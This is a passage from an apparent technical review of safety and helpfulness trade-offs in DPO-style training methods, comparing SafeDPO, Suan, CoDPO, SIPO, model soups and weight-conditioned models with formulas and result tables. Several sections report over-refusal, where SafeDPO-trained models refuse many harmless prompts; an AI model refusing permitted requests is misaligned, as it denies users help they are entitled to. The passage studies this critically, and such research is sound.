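Two papers from 2026 criticise SafeDPO on different grounds. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that its margin is a heuristic with no derivation behind it. They start from the reward $r-Cu$, where $C$ is now a fixed penalty for an unsafe response. Repeating the DPO derivation with the original helpfulness labels gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]+C(u_w-u_l)\big)$$

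This is SafeDPO's loss with $\Delta=C$. It is also MODPO's loss, apart from the scaling of $\beta$, when the only extra objective is a yes-or-no safety label. On the original pairs, the margin is therefore the penalty for an unsafe response, measured in units of helpfulness.

But Nguyen and colleagues then swap and discard pairs as SafeDPO does, because a very large $C$ makes training unstable. The swapped labels no longer show which response is more helpful, so the derivation doesn't apply to them. A safe response now always beats an unsafe one, and the optimal gap is infinite whatever the value of $C$. The margin is again a way to speed up training, as Kim and colleagues' proof implies.

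The more substantial change in BSO (Bregman safety optimisation) is a family of losses that weight pairs differently. The weight on a pair can't exceed 1 in SafeDPO, but it has no upper limit in BSO's preferred loss, so pairs with a safe winner and an unsafe loser can have far more influence. On a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, BSO's responses got better automated scores for both safety and helpfulness than those of SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF. The gain was larger on the smaller model.

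However, the method is sensitive to its settings. On the Qwen model, $C=30$ worked best, and safety fell at $C=40$ and above. The exponent that controls the extra weight worked best at 0.2, and both safety and helpfulness collapsed at 1. With the best settings, the formula as written initially gives a safe–unsafe pair about $2\times10^{15}$ times the weight of a pair with two safe responses. The results must therefore depend heavily on how the optimiser rescales or clips gradients.

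Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, criticise the behaviour of the trained models. They argue that DPO and SafeDPO cause over-refusal, lower the quality of ordinary answers, and reduce the probability of the preferred responses themselves, a problem called likelihood displacement. Their method, Suan, compares the model's own probabilities for the two responses and penalises each response separately for moving away from the reference model:

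$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+\tau\big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\Big(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ reduces the weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. In the worked example in the first section, the reference log-probabilities were −42 and −40, and DPO has the same loss whether training moves them to −40 and −43 or to −44 and −47. The second term, Suan's penalty, is 1.3 in the first case and 3.2 in the second before multiplying by $\beta$, so it discourages lowering both probabilities together.

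Cherednichenko and Klypa compared the methods on eight base models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them to follow instructions. DPO and SafeDPO resisted harmful requests best but refused more harmless prompts and gave lower-quality answers. IPO largely avoided those problems but made the models only slightly safer. Suan came close to DPO's safety without the over-refusal or the loss of quality. In a separate test, the probability of preferred responses fell markedly under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan.

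The main comparison is somewhat biased towards Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings through their own experiments but used published defaults for the other methods. However, when they varied $\beta$ for Suan, DPO and SafeDPO on Llama 3.1, Suan remained better on helpfulness and over-refusal throughout. Suan doesn't use safe/unsafe labels, so it imposes no limit or ban on harm. Its results suggest that better regularisation can achieve part of what the constrained methods are designed to do.

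Kim and colleagues' experiments predate both papers but bear on their criticisms. In their XSTest results, SafeDPO refused at least three times as many harmless prompts as any other method in the table, which supports the charge of over-refusal. Their human ratings come mostly from safety-related questions, so they can't show whether the quality of ordinary answers fell. They didn't measure likelihood displacement, although they warn that a large margin can lower the probability of unsafe responses so much that the model's text degenerates. In the ideal solution, the probability taken from unsafe responses goes to the safe ones in proportion to their existing shares, so a safe preferred response should become more likely. The fall that Cherednichenko and Klypa observed therefore suggests that SafeDPO, as trained in practice, moves probability to responses outside its dataset.

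## Training pairs on which the objectives disagree

SafeDPO reverses a pair when only its preferred response is unsafe. That is reasonable if safety always comes first, but in many conflict pairs neither label is wrong. *When Physical Preferences Meet Semantic Constraints* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs of generated videos in which the preferred video obeyed the laws of physics better. In 51.5% of these pairs, the preferred video matched the text prompt less well. For example, one prompt asked for a slice of lemon, and the preferred video had more convincing motion but showed a whole lemon. Ordinary DPO on this pair teaches the model some physics but also teaches it to ignore part of the prompt. Deleting the pair would lose the physics, so Meng and colleagues kept such pairs at a reduced weight.

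### Predicting the damage before training

Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, propose a way to predict from the dataset alone whether plain DPO will worsen performance on a second criterion. They give each response a cost on that criterion, such as its length. DPO moves probability from the rejected response to the preferred one. This raises the expected cost on a conflict pair, where the preferred response has the higher cost, and lowers it or leaves it unchanged on a matching pair, where the preferred response's cost is equal or lower. They call a net rise in expected cost "constraint drift".

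Suppose the model must choose between the two responses in a pair and picks the preferred one with probability $q$. Its expected cost is $q\,c_w+(1-q)\,c_l$, so a small increase in $q$ changes the cost by that increase times $\Delta c=c_w-c_l$. At the start of training, every implicit reward gap is zero, so DPO pushes equally hard on every pair. If equal pushes also have equal effects, the total change in cost depends only on the sum of the $\Delta c$ values. Liu and Yan split this sum into a ratio:

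$$\rho=\frac{\text{total cost reduction on matching pairs}}{\text{total cost increase on conflict pairs}}=\frac{(1-p)\,\overline{|\Delta c|}_{\text{match}}}{p\,\overline{\Delta c}_{\text{conflict}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of conflict pairs, and the bars mark averages. A ratio below 1 predicts drift.

In HelpSteer2, the more helpful response is longer in 57% of pairs, so helpfulness conflicts with brevity in those pairs and matches it in the other 43%. The total length reduction in the matching pairs is 0.71 times the total increase in the conflict pairs, which implies that the average length difference in matching pairs is 94% of that in conflict pairs. For example, if the average conflict pair adds 100 characters, 100 pairs contain 57 × 100 = 5,700 characters of increase and 43 × 94 = 4,042 of reduction, and 4,042/5,700 = 0.71.

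The ratio is below 1 exactly when preferred responses have a higher average cost than rejected ones, so a developer who only wants to know whether to expect drift can compare those two averages. The prediction is most reliable early in training. When Liu and Yan recalculated the ratio during training on HelpSteer2, using how strongly DPO was actually updating on each pair, it fell from 0.71 to 0.60.

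### Results on six datasets

Liu and Yan trained Qwen2.5-7B with plain DPO on six datasets. For the three question-answering datasets, the cost is the probability of choosing an incorrect answer.

| Dataset | Preference | Cost | Conflict pairs | Ratio | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | Length | 57% | 0.71 | +20 characters |
| TL;DR | Human choice | Length | 58% | 0.59 | +1 character |
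| GSM8K | Detailed explanation | Incorrect answer | 71% | 0.40 | +5.9 points |
| ARC | Reward-model score | Incorrect answer | 58% | 0.72 | +1.9 points |
| Math-Calc | Density of calculations | Incorrect answer | 56% | 0.80 | +2.6 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Based on a safety score | 2.5% | 1 or more | −0.003 |

The ratio predicted the direction of drift on all six datasets, but a count of conflict pairs would have done the same. Such pairs make up over half of five datasets and almost none of the sixth. A harder test would need a dataset with rare but severe conflicts. If 20% of pairs conflicted and their cost differences were ten times as large as those in matching pairs, the ratio would be 0.4, while a count would suggest no problem.

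These figures also describe a choice between the two existing responses in each training pair, so a drift of 20 characters doesn't mean the model's own answers became 20 characters longer.

The ratio is also meant to show how much weight conflict pairs can keep without causing drift. Liu and Yan varied the average weight of these pairs from 0 to 1 and found that drift changed sign at about 0.76 on HelpSteer2, 0.61 on ARC, 0.50 on Math-Calc, 0.43 on TL;DR and 0.27 on GSM8K. The ratio was 0.11 to 0.30 too high on all of these except HelpSteer2.

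### Why so few PKU-SafeRLHF pairs conflict

The 2.5% for PKU-SafeRLHF is surprising because researchers often use this dataset to study the conflict between helpfulness and safety. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the two labels disagree on 53.8% of pairs in BeaverTails, the predecessor of PKU-SafeRLHF.

Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as a conflict. If labellers rank two responses for harmlessness, one of them wins even when both are harmless. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) instead counted PKU-SafeRLHF pairs in which the responses differed in severity level and the more helpful one was not the safer one. It found 3,552 among about 90,000, or 4%, close to Liu and Yan's figure.

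Noisy labels also create apparent conflicts between objectives. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers judging a single criterion disagreed on almost 40% of pairs. If each label came from one person, labels for helpfulness and harmlessness would conflict about that often even if the two criteria always favoured the same response. Asking annotators about helpfulness and safety separately reduces the noise somewhat. Dai and colleagues found that agreement rose from 62% for a single overall preference to 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety.

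Liu and Yan call PKU-SafeRLHF self-correcting, meaning that matching pairs undo the harm from conflict pairs. But plain DPO lowered the expected cost only from about 0.496 to 0.493, and the drop should have been much larger if 97.5% of the pairs had trained the model to be safer. Liu and Yan count ties as matching pairs, so the two responses in many of these pairs may have differed little or not at all in safety.

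A ratio above 1 also doesn't mean that the trained model will be safe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 PKU-SafeRLHF pairs whose labels mark the safer response. GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe, since the safer of two harmful answers is still harmful. Safety also depends on which labels are used. In the 30,000-pair version that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the preferred response is the more helpful one. Kim and colleagues trained a model on such pairs with plain DPO, and most of its responses were unsafe.

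### CoDPO's weights and margin

Liu and Yan's method, conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO), leaves the data alone if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, it keeps matching pairs at full weight and gives each conflict pair the weight

$$w=\exp\!\big(-(|\Delta s|/\tau)^8\big)$$

where $\Delta s$ is the difference between the two responses' scores on the second criterion. CoDPO chooses $\tau$ so that the average weight of conflict pairs equals the ratio, which is 0.71 for HelpSteer2. Meng and colleagues used the same formula with an exponent of 1 and set $\tau$ by hand.

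The exponent of 8 makes the weight drop sharply as the conflict grows past $\tau$. A pair whose conflict is half of $\tau$ keeps 99.6% of its weight, one at $\tau$ keeps 37%, and one at 1.5 times $\tau$ keeps almost none. CoDPO therefore keeps pairs with mild conflicts and removes those with severe ones, which reduces the harm from conflict pairs more than giving them all a weight of 0.71 would. On HelpSteer2, raising the exponent increased the reduction in drift from 22% to 75% and barely changed how well the model learned the preferences.

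CoDPO also adds an offset to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\log\sigma\big(\beta[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]+\beta\lambda\,\Delta c\big)\Big]$$

Apart from scaling, this is MODPO's margin with an adjustable strength $\lambda$. It weakens the push on conflict pairs and strengthens it on matching pairs. On GSM8K, where 71% of pairs conflict and $\Delta c$ is 1 or −1, an offset of magnitude about 0.84 should cancel the initial drift. It changes DPO's push from 0.5 on every pair to 0.30 on conflict pairs and 0.70 on matching pairs. For every 100 pairs, the total push is then 21 towards incorrect answers and 20 towards correct ones, compared with 35.5 and 14.5 without the offset.

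The weights have already removed some drift, so CoDPO starts with a tenth of this offset. Every 500 steps, it estimates the expected cost on the training pairs and adds another tenth if the cost has risen since the last check.

Deleting every conflict pair would be simpler, and in Liu and Yan's experiments it made drift negative on the five datasets with many conflicts. But on four of them, the model kept only 7–41% of plain DPO's gain in choosing the preferred response, and on TL;DR it chose that response less often than the untrained model did.

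### How CoDPO compares with other methods

Liu and Yan compared CoDPO with MODPO, SafeDPO, parameter merging and two other constrained versions of DPO (PD-DPO and C2-DPO). The table shows drift and the average probability of choosing the preferred response in each pair.

| Method | HelpSteer2 drift (characters) | HelpSteer2 preferred | GSM8K drift (points) | GSM8K preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
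| Starting model | – | 45.4% | – | 35.1% |
| Plain DPO | +59 | 56.6% | +12.9 | 45.3% |
| CoDPO | +18.7 | 64.0% | +8.2 | 55.1% |
| Merged models | +3 | 50.9% | +1.8 | 40.6% |
| C2-DPO | about 0 | 45.7% | +0.4 | 35.3% |
| MODPO | −74 | 50.2% | −18.0 | 36.5% |
| PD-DPO | −128 | 45.2% | −36.0 | 28.9% |
| SafeDPO | −132 | 43.7% | −35.3 | 28.4% |

CoDPO learned the preferences best of these settings, but it left positive drift on all four datasets. It removed 68% of plain DPO's drift on HelpSteer2, 36% on GSM8K, 16% on ARC and only 7% on Math-Calc. The remaining drift may be acceptable if the second criterion is length, but if it is correctness or safety, a developer may prefer merged models, which kept drift close to zero and still learned some of the preferences. The MODPO row shows the setting with the least drift in either direction. Other MODPO settings learned the preferences better than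 CoDPO did, but with roughly 1.5 to 5 times as much drift.

CoDPO learned the preferences better than plain DPO, which is odd because when Liu and Yan varied only the weights, an average weight of 0.7 slightly lowered the probability of the preferred response on all four datasets. CoDPO's gain must come from the offset or from some other difference between the experiments.

The judge models didn't confirm that CoDPO's answers were better than plain DPO's. On HelpSteer2 prompts, JudgeLM-13B preferred CoDPO's answer in 14.1% of comparisons and plain DPO's in 10.5%, and rated the rest as ties. CoDPO beat SafeDPO by 86.3% to 0% and MODPO by 52.2% to 7.7%, but it mostly tied with C2-DPO, which had barely changed the starting model's preferences. The judge's verdicts evidently reflected the damage some methods did to the answers, but not the benefit of learning the preferences.

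### Two different figures for plain DPO

Plain DPO's drift on HelpSteer2 is +59 characters in the comparison of methods but +20 in the experiment on six datasets. On GSM8K, ARC and Math-Calc, the drift is also two to three times as large in the comparison. Yet on all four datasets, the probability of the preferred response is the same in both experiments to three decimal places. Liu and Yan's main text doesn't explain the discrepancy.

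A lower starting cost for the same trained model can't explain the comparison's larger drift on the three question-answering datasets. In the six-dataset experiment, plain DPO ended with an expected cost of 0.422 on GSM8K, so a drift of 0.129 would require a starting cost of 0.293. PD-DPO could not then have lowered the cost by 0.360, because the cost is a probability and can't be negative. The same contradiction arises on ARC and Math-Calc. Liu and Yan must have used different trained models or calculated the cost differently, and the identical probabilities make different models unlikely.

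The discrepancy affects how well the ratio seems to work. In the six-dataset experiment, drift on HelpSteer2 was −5 characters with an average conflict weight of 0.7. In the comparison, it was +20 characters with the ratio's own value of 0.71 and no offset. So it is unclear whether the weights alone can prevent drift on this dataset, and figures from the two sets of results shouldn't be compared.

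### Reward Consistency Sampling

CoDPO works with the responses already in the dataset. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead builds new "reward-consistent" pairs, in which the preferred response scores higher on every objective.

Xu and colleagues base their argument on the gradient of methods such as MODPO, where the margin changes the size of a pair's update. The second objective therefore increases the update on a consistent pair and reduces it on an inconsistent one. They conclude that consistent pairs ensure improvement on every objective, but they analyse only the gradient on the pair itself.

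They tested the idea on a Llama 3 model, which they trained first for harmlessness and then for helpfulness on UltraFeedback. They measured harmlessness as the share of harmless responses to AdvBench prompts, and helpfulness as the win rate against the supervised starting model, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Pairs used for helpfulness training | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 35.9% |
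| All pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Only inconsistent pairs | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Only consistent pairs | 91.0% | 43.4% |

Filtering preserved harmlessness but lost about four fifths of the gain in helpfulness, perhaps because it left less data. It can also remove a large part of a dataset. Xu and colleagues report that 60% of HelpSteer2 pairs are inconsistent for helpfulness and harmlessness, although *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gave 40%.

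Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS) replaces the missing pairs in three steps:

1. Generate eight new responses to each prompt and add the two original ones.
2. Score all ten with a reward model for each objective and keep only the consistent pairs.
3. Choose the pair with the largest gap on the new objective when training on one objective after another, or on the weighted sum when training on all of them together.

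Ten responses form 45 pairs. With two objectives and no tied scores, the objectives agree on at least one pair unless they rank the responses in exactly opposite orders. A pair on which they agree is therefore usually easy to find, but its preferred response may still be unsafe, because it only has to be safer than the rejected one.

In the main test of training on both objectives together, Xu and colleagues mixed 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF with 10,000 from UltraFeedback.

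| Training method | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| DPO on new pairs with the highest and lowest average scores | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| DPO on RCS pairs | 96.3% | 77.0% |

Most of the gain in harmlessness came from generating and scoring new responses, since training on pairs chosen by average score alone already brought harmlessness to 94.0%. The consistency rule raised harmlessness by another 2.3 points and helpfulness by 6.9. With truthfulness as a third objective, RCS again scored highest on all three measures.

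In sequential training on HelpSteer2, the consistency rule more clearly traded helpfulness for harmlessness. RCS reached 84.2% on harmlessness and 62.9% on helpfulness, compared with 70.0% and 69.6% without the rule. Choosing consistent pairs at random, rather than by the largest helpfulness gap, gave 86.7% and 55.0%. Xu and colleagues also found that adding back 5–10% of mildly inconsistent pairs could improve helpfulness with little loss of harmlessness, but that adding back more than about 20% reduced harmlessness. None of these tests measures refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so they could miss over-refusal.

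### SIPO's rewritten responses

Li and colleagues tested how conflict pairs affect training by using equally large subsets of BeaverTails and HelpSteer in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were conflicts. As the share of conflicts rose, the Pareto fronts of both MODPO and merged models got worse. At 90%, the merged models performed almost the same as the untrained model. However, with fewer conflicts, changing the objectives' weights had less effect on the results. Conflict pairs seem to help a model learn the extremes of a trade-off, even though they worsen its overall performance.

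When two DPO losses have opposite labels for the same pair, their gradients are opposite only in direction, and loss weighting still has an optimum. Li and colleagues' explanation of the damage, that the two losses are exact opposites, therefore isn't quite right. But training on such a pair can only teach the model how to divide probability between two flawed responses. If response A is more helpful and response B is safer, neither label gives the model an example of a response that is both helpful and safe.

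Their method, SIPO (self-improvement DPO towards Pareto optimality), adds a response C that should be better than A and B on both objectives. Preferring C to A and C to B then creates no conflict. SIPO produces these responses as follows:

1. Train one model per objective with ordinary DPO.
2. Generate responses by combining the models' next-token predictions at several different weightings, a technique called MOD.
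3. Have the combined models review each response for flaws on every objective and rewrite it.
4. Keep a response only if its implicit reward is higher than that of both originals for every objective, as well as for several merged models. If more than one passes, choose the one with the highest average reward.
5. Train each model further with DPO, using the new response as preferred and each original as rejected, plus a term that keeps the new response likely.

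On a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, SIPO had a better Pareto front than MODPO, merged models, loss weighting and MOD alone on both datasets. On BeaverTails, SIPO improved the helpfulness reward by an average of 2.1 points and the harmlessness reward by 3.0. Removing the filter hurt performance more than removing the rewriting step.

The new responses didn't always meet the standard set for them. Li and colleagues used separate reward models to compare their average scores with those of the responses that labellers had preferred on each objective. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored higher on correctness and verbosity. On BeaverTails, they scored much higher on harmlessness but 0.4 points (about 12%) lower on helpfulness. The filter relied on the DPO models' implicit rewards, which evidently overestimated helpfulness.

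SIPO also brought no improvement when Li and colleagues replaced the conflict pairs with pairs on which the objectives agreed, and it sometimes did worse than MOD without further training. Its benefit therefore seems to depend on having conflicts to resolve. The main version also takes a lot of compute to use, because it still combines the predictions of one model per objective whenever it generates an answer.

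## Choosing the weights, and one model that serves many weightings

SIPO's combined models, MODPO and loss weighting all need a weight for each objective. A developer who thinks safety matters as much as quality might give each a weight of 50%, but safety may then have almost no influence on the resulting model's behaviour, or be the only influence on it.

### Why a weight doesn't measure importance

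A weight multiplies a score, so its effect depends on how widely that score varies. It also depends on $\beta$. The table uses the detailed and cautious answers from the section on composite rewards. It shows how often the optimal model gives the detailed answer, assuming the reference model gives both equally often.

| $\beta$ | Safety weight 50% | Safety weight 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
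| 1 | 62% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.2% |

The same change in weight has almost no effect at $\beta=10$ and reverses the model's behaviour at $\beta=0.1$.

In DPO, $\beta$ also depends on the labels. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) writes it as $\beta=\lambda/s$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $s$ is the noise in the labellers' choices, which the standard derivation sets to 1. If safety labels are twice as noisy as quality labels, a reward model trained on them estimates safety gaps at half their true size, so safety has half the influence its weight suggests.

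The effect of a weight also depends on the other objectives. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments at NVIDIA, brevity was much easier to learn than correctness, and they had to cut the weight of the length reward to a quarter before overlong answers clearly became more common. Once they gave that reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight had a steady effect. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also found that objectives need different amounts of training effort, and adjusts the weights during training to compensate. Even so, two of the models it tested became less accurate whenever their answers got shorter.

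### Training at several weights

The direct solution is to train one model for each of several weightings, test them all on held-out prompts, plot the results and choose a model. A developer might take the most helpful model among those that respond safely at least 99% of the time. The developer can then choose based on measured behaviour, without having to interpret the weights.

The compute required rises quickly with the number of objectives. With $n$ objectives and weights in steps of $1/m$, there are $\binom{n+m-1}{n-1}$ weightings. The last column of the table assumes 4 GPU hours per model, which is what MODPO needed in Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments.

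| Objectives | Weightings, steps of 25% | Weightings, steps of 10% | GPU hours, steps of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 11 | 44 |
| 3 | 15 | 66 | 264 |
| 5 | 70 | 1,001 | 4,004 |

A coarse grid is cheaper but can miss the useful region, since a small change in the weights can produce a very different model.

A single model also can't suit everybody. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that if two weightings favour different responses and the KL penalty is weak enough, a model trained for one weighting is suboptimal under the other. To serve users who want different weightings, a developer must either keep several models or find a way to change the weighting without retraining.

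### Averaging the parameters of trained models

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains only one model per objective. The models all start from the same parameters $\theta_0$ and end with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$. The model for a weighting $\mathbf{w}$ then has parameters $\sum_i w_i\theta_i$, so it needs no further training. A developer can also test several of these weighted averages on held-out prompts and keep the best. A DPO soup averages models trained with DPO in the same way.

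The method assumes that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the average of the original models' scores, and that the averaged models lie on the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues tested both assumptions on LLaMA-7B, using reinforcement learning. For summaries of news and Reddit posts, they compared the averaged models with models trained separately at many weightings. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. The two approaches did about equally well on these tasks, with areas of 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate training on news, and 1.176 and 1.186 on Reddit.

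This need not hold in general, even for very simple rewards. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two parameters, $x$ and $y$:

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

The best parameters are $(1,1)$ for the first reward and $(3,-1)$ for the second, which average to $(2,0)$. But the second reward is four times as steep in $y$, so the optimum for equal weights is $(2,-0.6)$.

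| Parameters | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Equal-weight reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,\,0)$, the average | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| $(2,\,-0.6)$, the optimum | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |
| $(1.6,\,-0.26)$ | −1.95 | −4.15 | −3.05 |

The average satisfies the first assumption but not the second, because the point in the last row scores higher than it on both rewards. Changing the proportions of the average doesn't help, because the Pareto front curves between the two models and the straight line between them touches it only at the ends.

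Xie and colleagues therefore train the original models on mixed rewards. In the example, one model gives 60% of the weight to the first reward and the other gives 60% to the second. Their average is about $(2,-0.58)$, very close to the optimum.

Language models add another difficulty, because their outputs don't depend on their parameters in a simple way. If each model $\pi_i$ is optimal for its own reward with the same $\beta$ and reference model, and the weights sum to 1, then

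$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted reward. Reaching it requires multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and averaging the models' parameters generally gives a different result. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that in some cases no parameter average gives the optimum.

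Their method, MOD, applies the product to each next-token prediction. This is an approximation, because the formula concerns the probabilities of whole responses. With three equally weighted objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of a model with averaged parameters. In the safety experiments, MOD did slightly worse than MODPO but didn't require retraining for each weighting. However, MOD must run every model for every token, whereas an averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single one.

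### MO-ODPO: weights in the prompt

Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO) trains one model to follow weights that it reads in its prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, repeat these steps:

1. Draw a random weighting, with each weight rounded to one decimal place.
2. Write it in front of a training prompt, for example as a helpfulness of 0.8 and a harmlessness of 0.2.
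3. Generate two responses with the current model.
4. Score both with one reward model per objective, and combine the scores using the weights.
5. Take a DPO step with the higher-scoring response as preferred.

The model can learn what the weights mean only from conflict pairs, where each response is better on one objective. A response that is better on both objectives is preferred under every weighting. But if a response scores 0.3 higher on helpfulness and 0.1 lower on harmlessness, it is preferred only when helpfulness has more than 25% of the weight, so the label depends on the weights in the prompt.

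Gupta and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models on HH-RLHF and on Reddit summaries, then tested each at 11 weightings. MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than rewarded soups and two other methods that put weights or target scores in the prompt. Soups of online-DPO models scored higher on each single objective but gave worse trade-offs at intermediate weightings. The reward models used in training also scored the responses, so they had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses as well. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3–15% higher than those of the competing methods.

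One prompt was a question about how to use a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, MO-ODPO's model advised against it and listed the risks, while a model trained by reinforcement learning with the same kind of prompt suggested creating a fake CV. With 80% on harmlessness, both models declined.

### COS-DPO: weights as an input to the network

MO-ODPO needs reward models and fresh responses throughout training. COS-DPO (conditioned one-shot DPO, earlier called HyperDPO) uses existing preference pairs. At each step, Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO*, draw a random weighting $\mathbf{w}$, feed it to the network and lower the weighted sum of losses:

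$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\mathbf{w})\big)\Big]$$

For language models, COS-DPO passes the weights through a small additional network instead of writing them as text. The network turns them into a mask that rescales eight trainable vectors placed in front of the prompt. COS-DPO uses the same loss as loss weighting, so it also averages choice probabilities instead of rewards.

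Ren and colleagues compared COS-DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with a DPO soup and with loss weighting, which needs a separate run for each of 11 weightings. They measured hypervolume, the area between a front and a fixed bad point, where larger is better.

| Method | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: hours | Alpaca-7B: hypervolume | Alpaca-7B: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting, 11 runs | 0.177 | 4.2 | 0.169 | 26.2 |
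| DPO soup | 0.184 | 0.8 | 0.143 | 4.8 |
| COS-DPO | 0.194 | 0.4 | 0.169 | 2.4 |

On the larger model, COS-DPO matched 11 separate runs in about a tenth of the time, while the soup was clearly worse. However, the fronts plot losses on held-out preference pairs, so they show how well the models predict labels, not how well they write answers.

COS-DPO also lets a developer change $\beta$ after training. The optimal implicit reward stays the same when $\beta$ changes, so doubling $\beta$ should halve every log-ratio between the trained and reference models. Halving the log-ratios directly has the same effect as retraining with the doubled $\beta$, at least in the ideal case. Ren and colleagues confirmed this on a web-search ranking task. They also describe a version that takes a separate $\beta$ for each objective as input.

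### Which weightings to train on

A model that takes the objective weights as input can be trained on only a limited number of weightings, and it may perform badly on others. Gupta and colleagues sampled the training weightings from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls whether most weightings are lopsided ($\alpha<1$) or balanced ($\alpha>1$). On HH-RLHF, a low $\alpha$ produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On Reddit summaries, a high $\alpha$ produced a model whose summaries barely changed with the weights.

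Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, change the distribution of weightings during training. Their method, MAESTRO, first generates responses to a few prompts under random weightings. It shifts the distribution towards weightings whose responses received low composite scores, then draws new weightings from it and trains the model on them. MAESTRO trains with PPO, not DPO, but a developer could choose the weightings for MO-ODPO in the same way.

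A composite score can be low because the objectives conflict, even when the model needs no more training. Suppose one response scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the only alternative scores 0 and 1. The best possible composite is 1 when a single objective has all the weight, but only 0.5 when the weights are equal. Even a perfect model would therefore score lowest at equal weights, and MAESTRO would keep training it there. Comparing each score with the best possible one would avoid this, but would require knowing the best possible score for every weighting.

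MAESTRO still worked well in practice. On HH-RLHF, Lee and colleagues compared it with three fixed distributions. Of the three, the most balanced did best on the pair of harmlessness and helpfulness, but worst on the pair of humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. On BeaverTails, its training took 9 GPU hours, compared with 18.5 for rewarded soups and 102 for 11 separate reinforcement-learning runs.

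### MI-EPO: making the weights matter

Even with suitable weightings, a model may partly ignore the numbers in its prompt. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* found that the rewards of MO-ODPO's responses varied a lot under any one weighting and overlapped heavily between weightings. Its method, MI-EPO, adds a term to the loss that makes a response less likely under weights other than those that produced it:

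$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_w\big[h_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{w}^+)-h_\theta(y\mid x,\mathbf{w}^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here the model wrote $y$ under the weighting $\mathbf{w}^+$, and $\mathbf{w}^-$ is another random weighting. Training changes only the second log-ratio, so the model doesn't simply become more confident in whatever it wrote.

| Experiment | Hypervolume, MO-ODPO | Hypervolume, MI-EPO | Spread, MO-ODPO | Spread, MI-EPO |
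|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, two objectives | 1.54 | 2.70 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, two objectives | 1.68 | 1.98 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, three objectives | 3.12 | 5.84 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

"Spread" measures how much rewards vary under the same weighting, so lower is better. MI-EPO improved it substantially only on Alpaca-7B.

The additional term may not explain the whole gain. According to the paper, setting $\beta_w$ to zero turns MI-EPO into MO-ODPO. But the published loss would then add up one DPO loss per objective, whereas MO-ODPO, as described by Gupta and colleagues, gives each pair a single label based on the composite score. The two losses have different optima on pairs where the objectives disagree.

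The additional term also does not depend on the rewards. If somebody asks for the capital of France, the same short answer is best under almost any weighting, but the term still makes that answer less likely under $\mathbf{w}^-$, even when $\mathbf{w}^-$ is nearly the same as $\mathbf{w}^+$. The ordinary DPO losses have to counteract this.

### Choosing which comparisons to label

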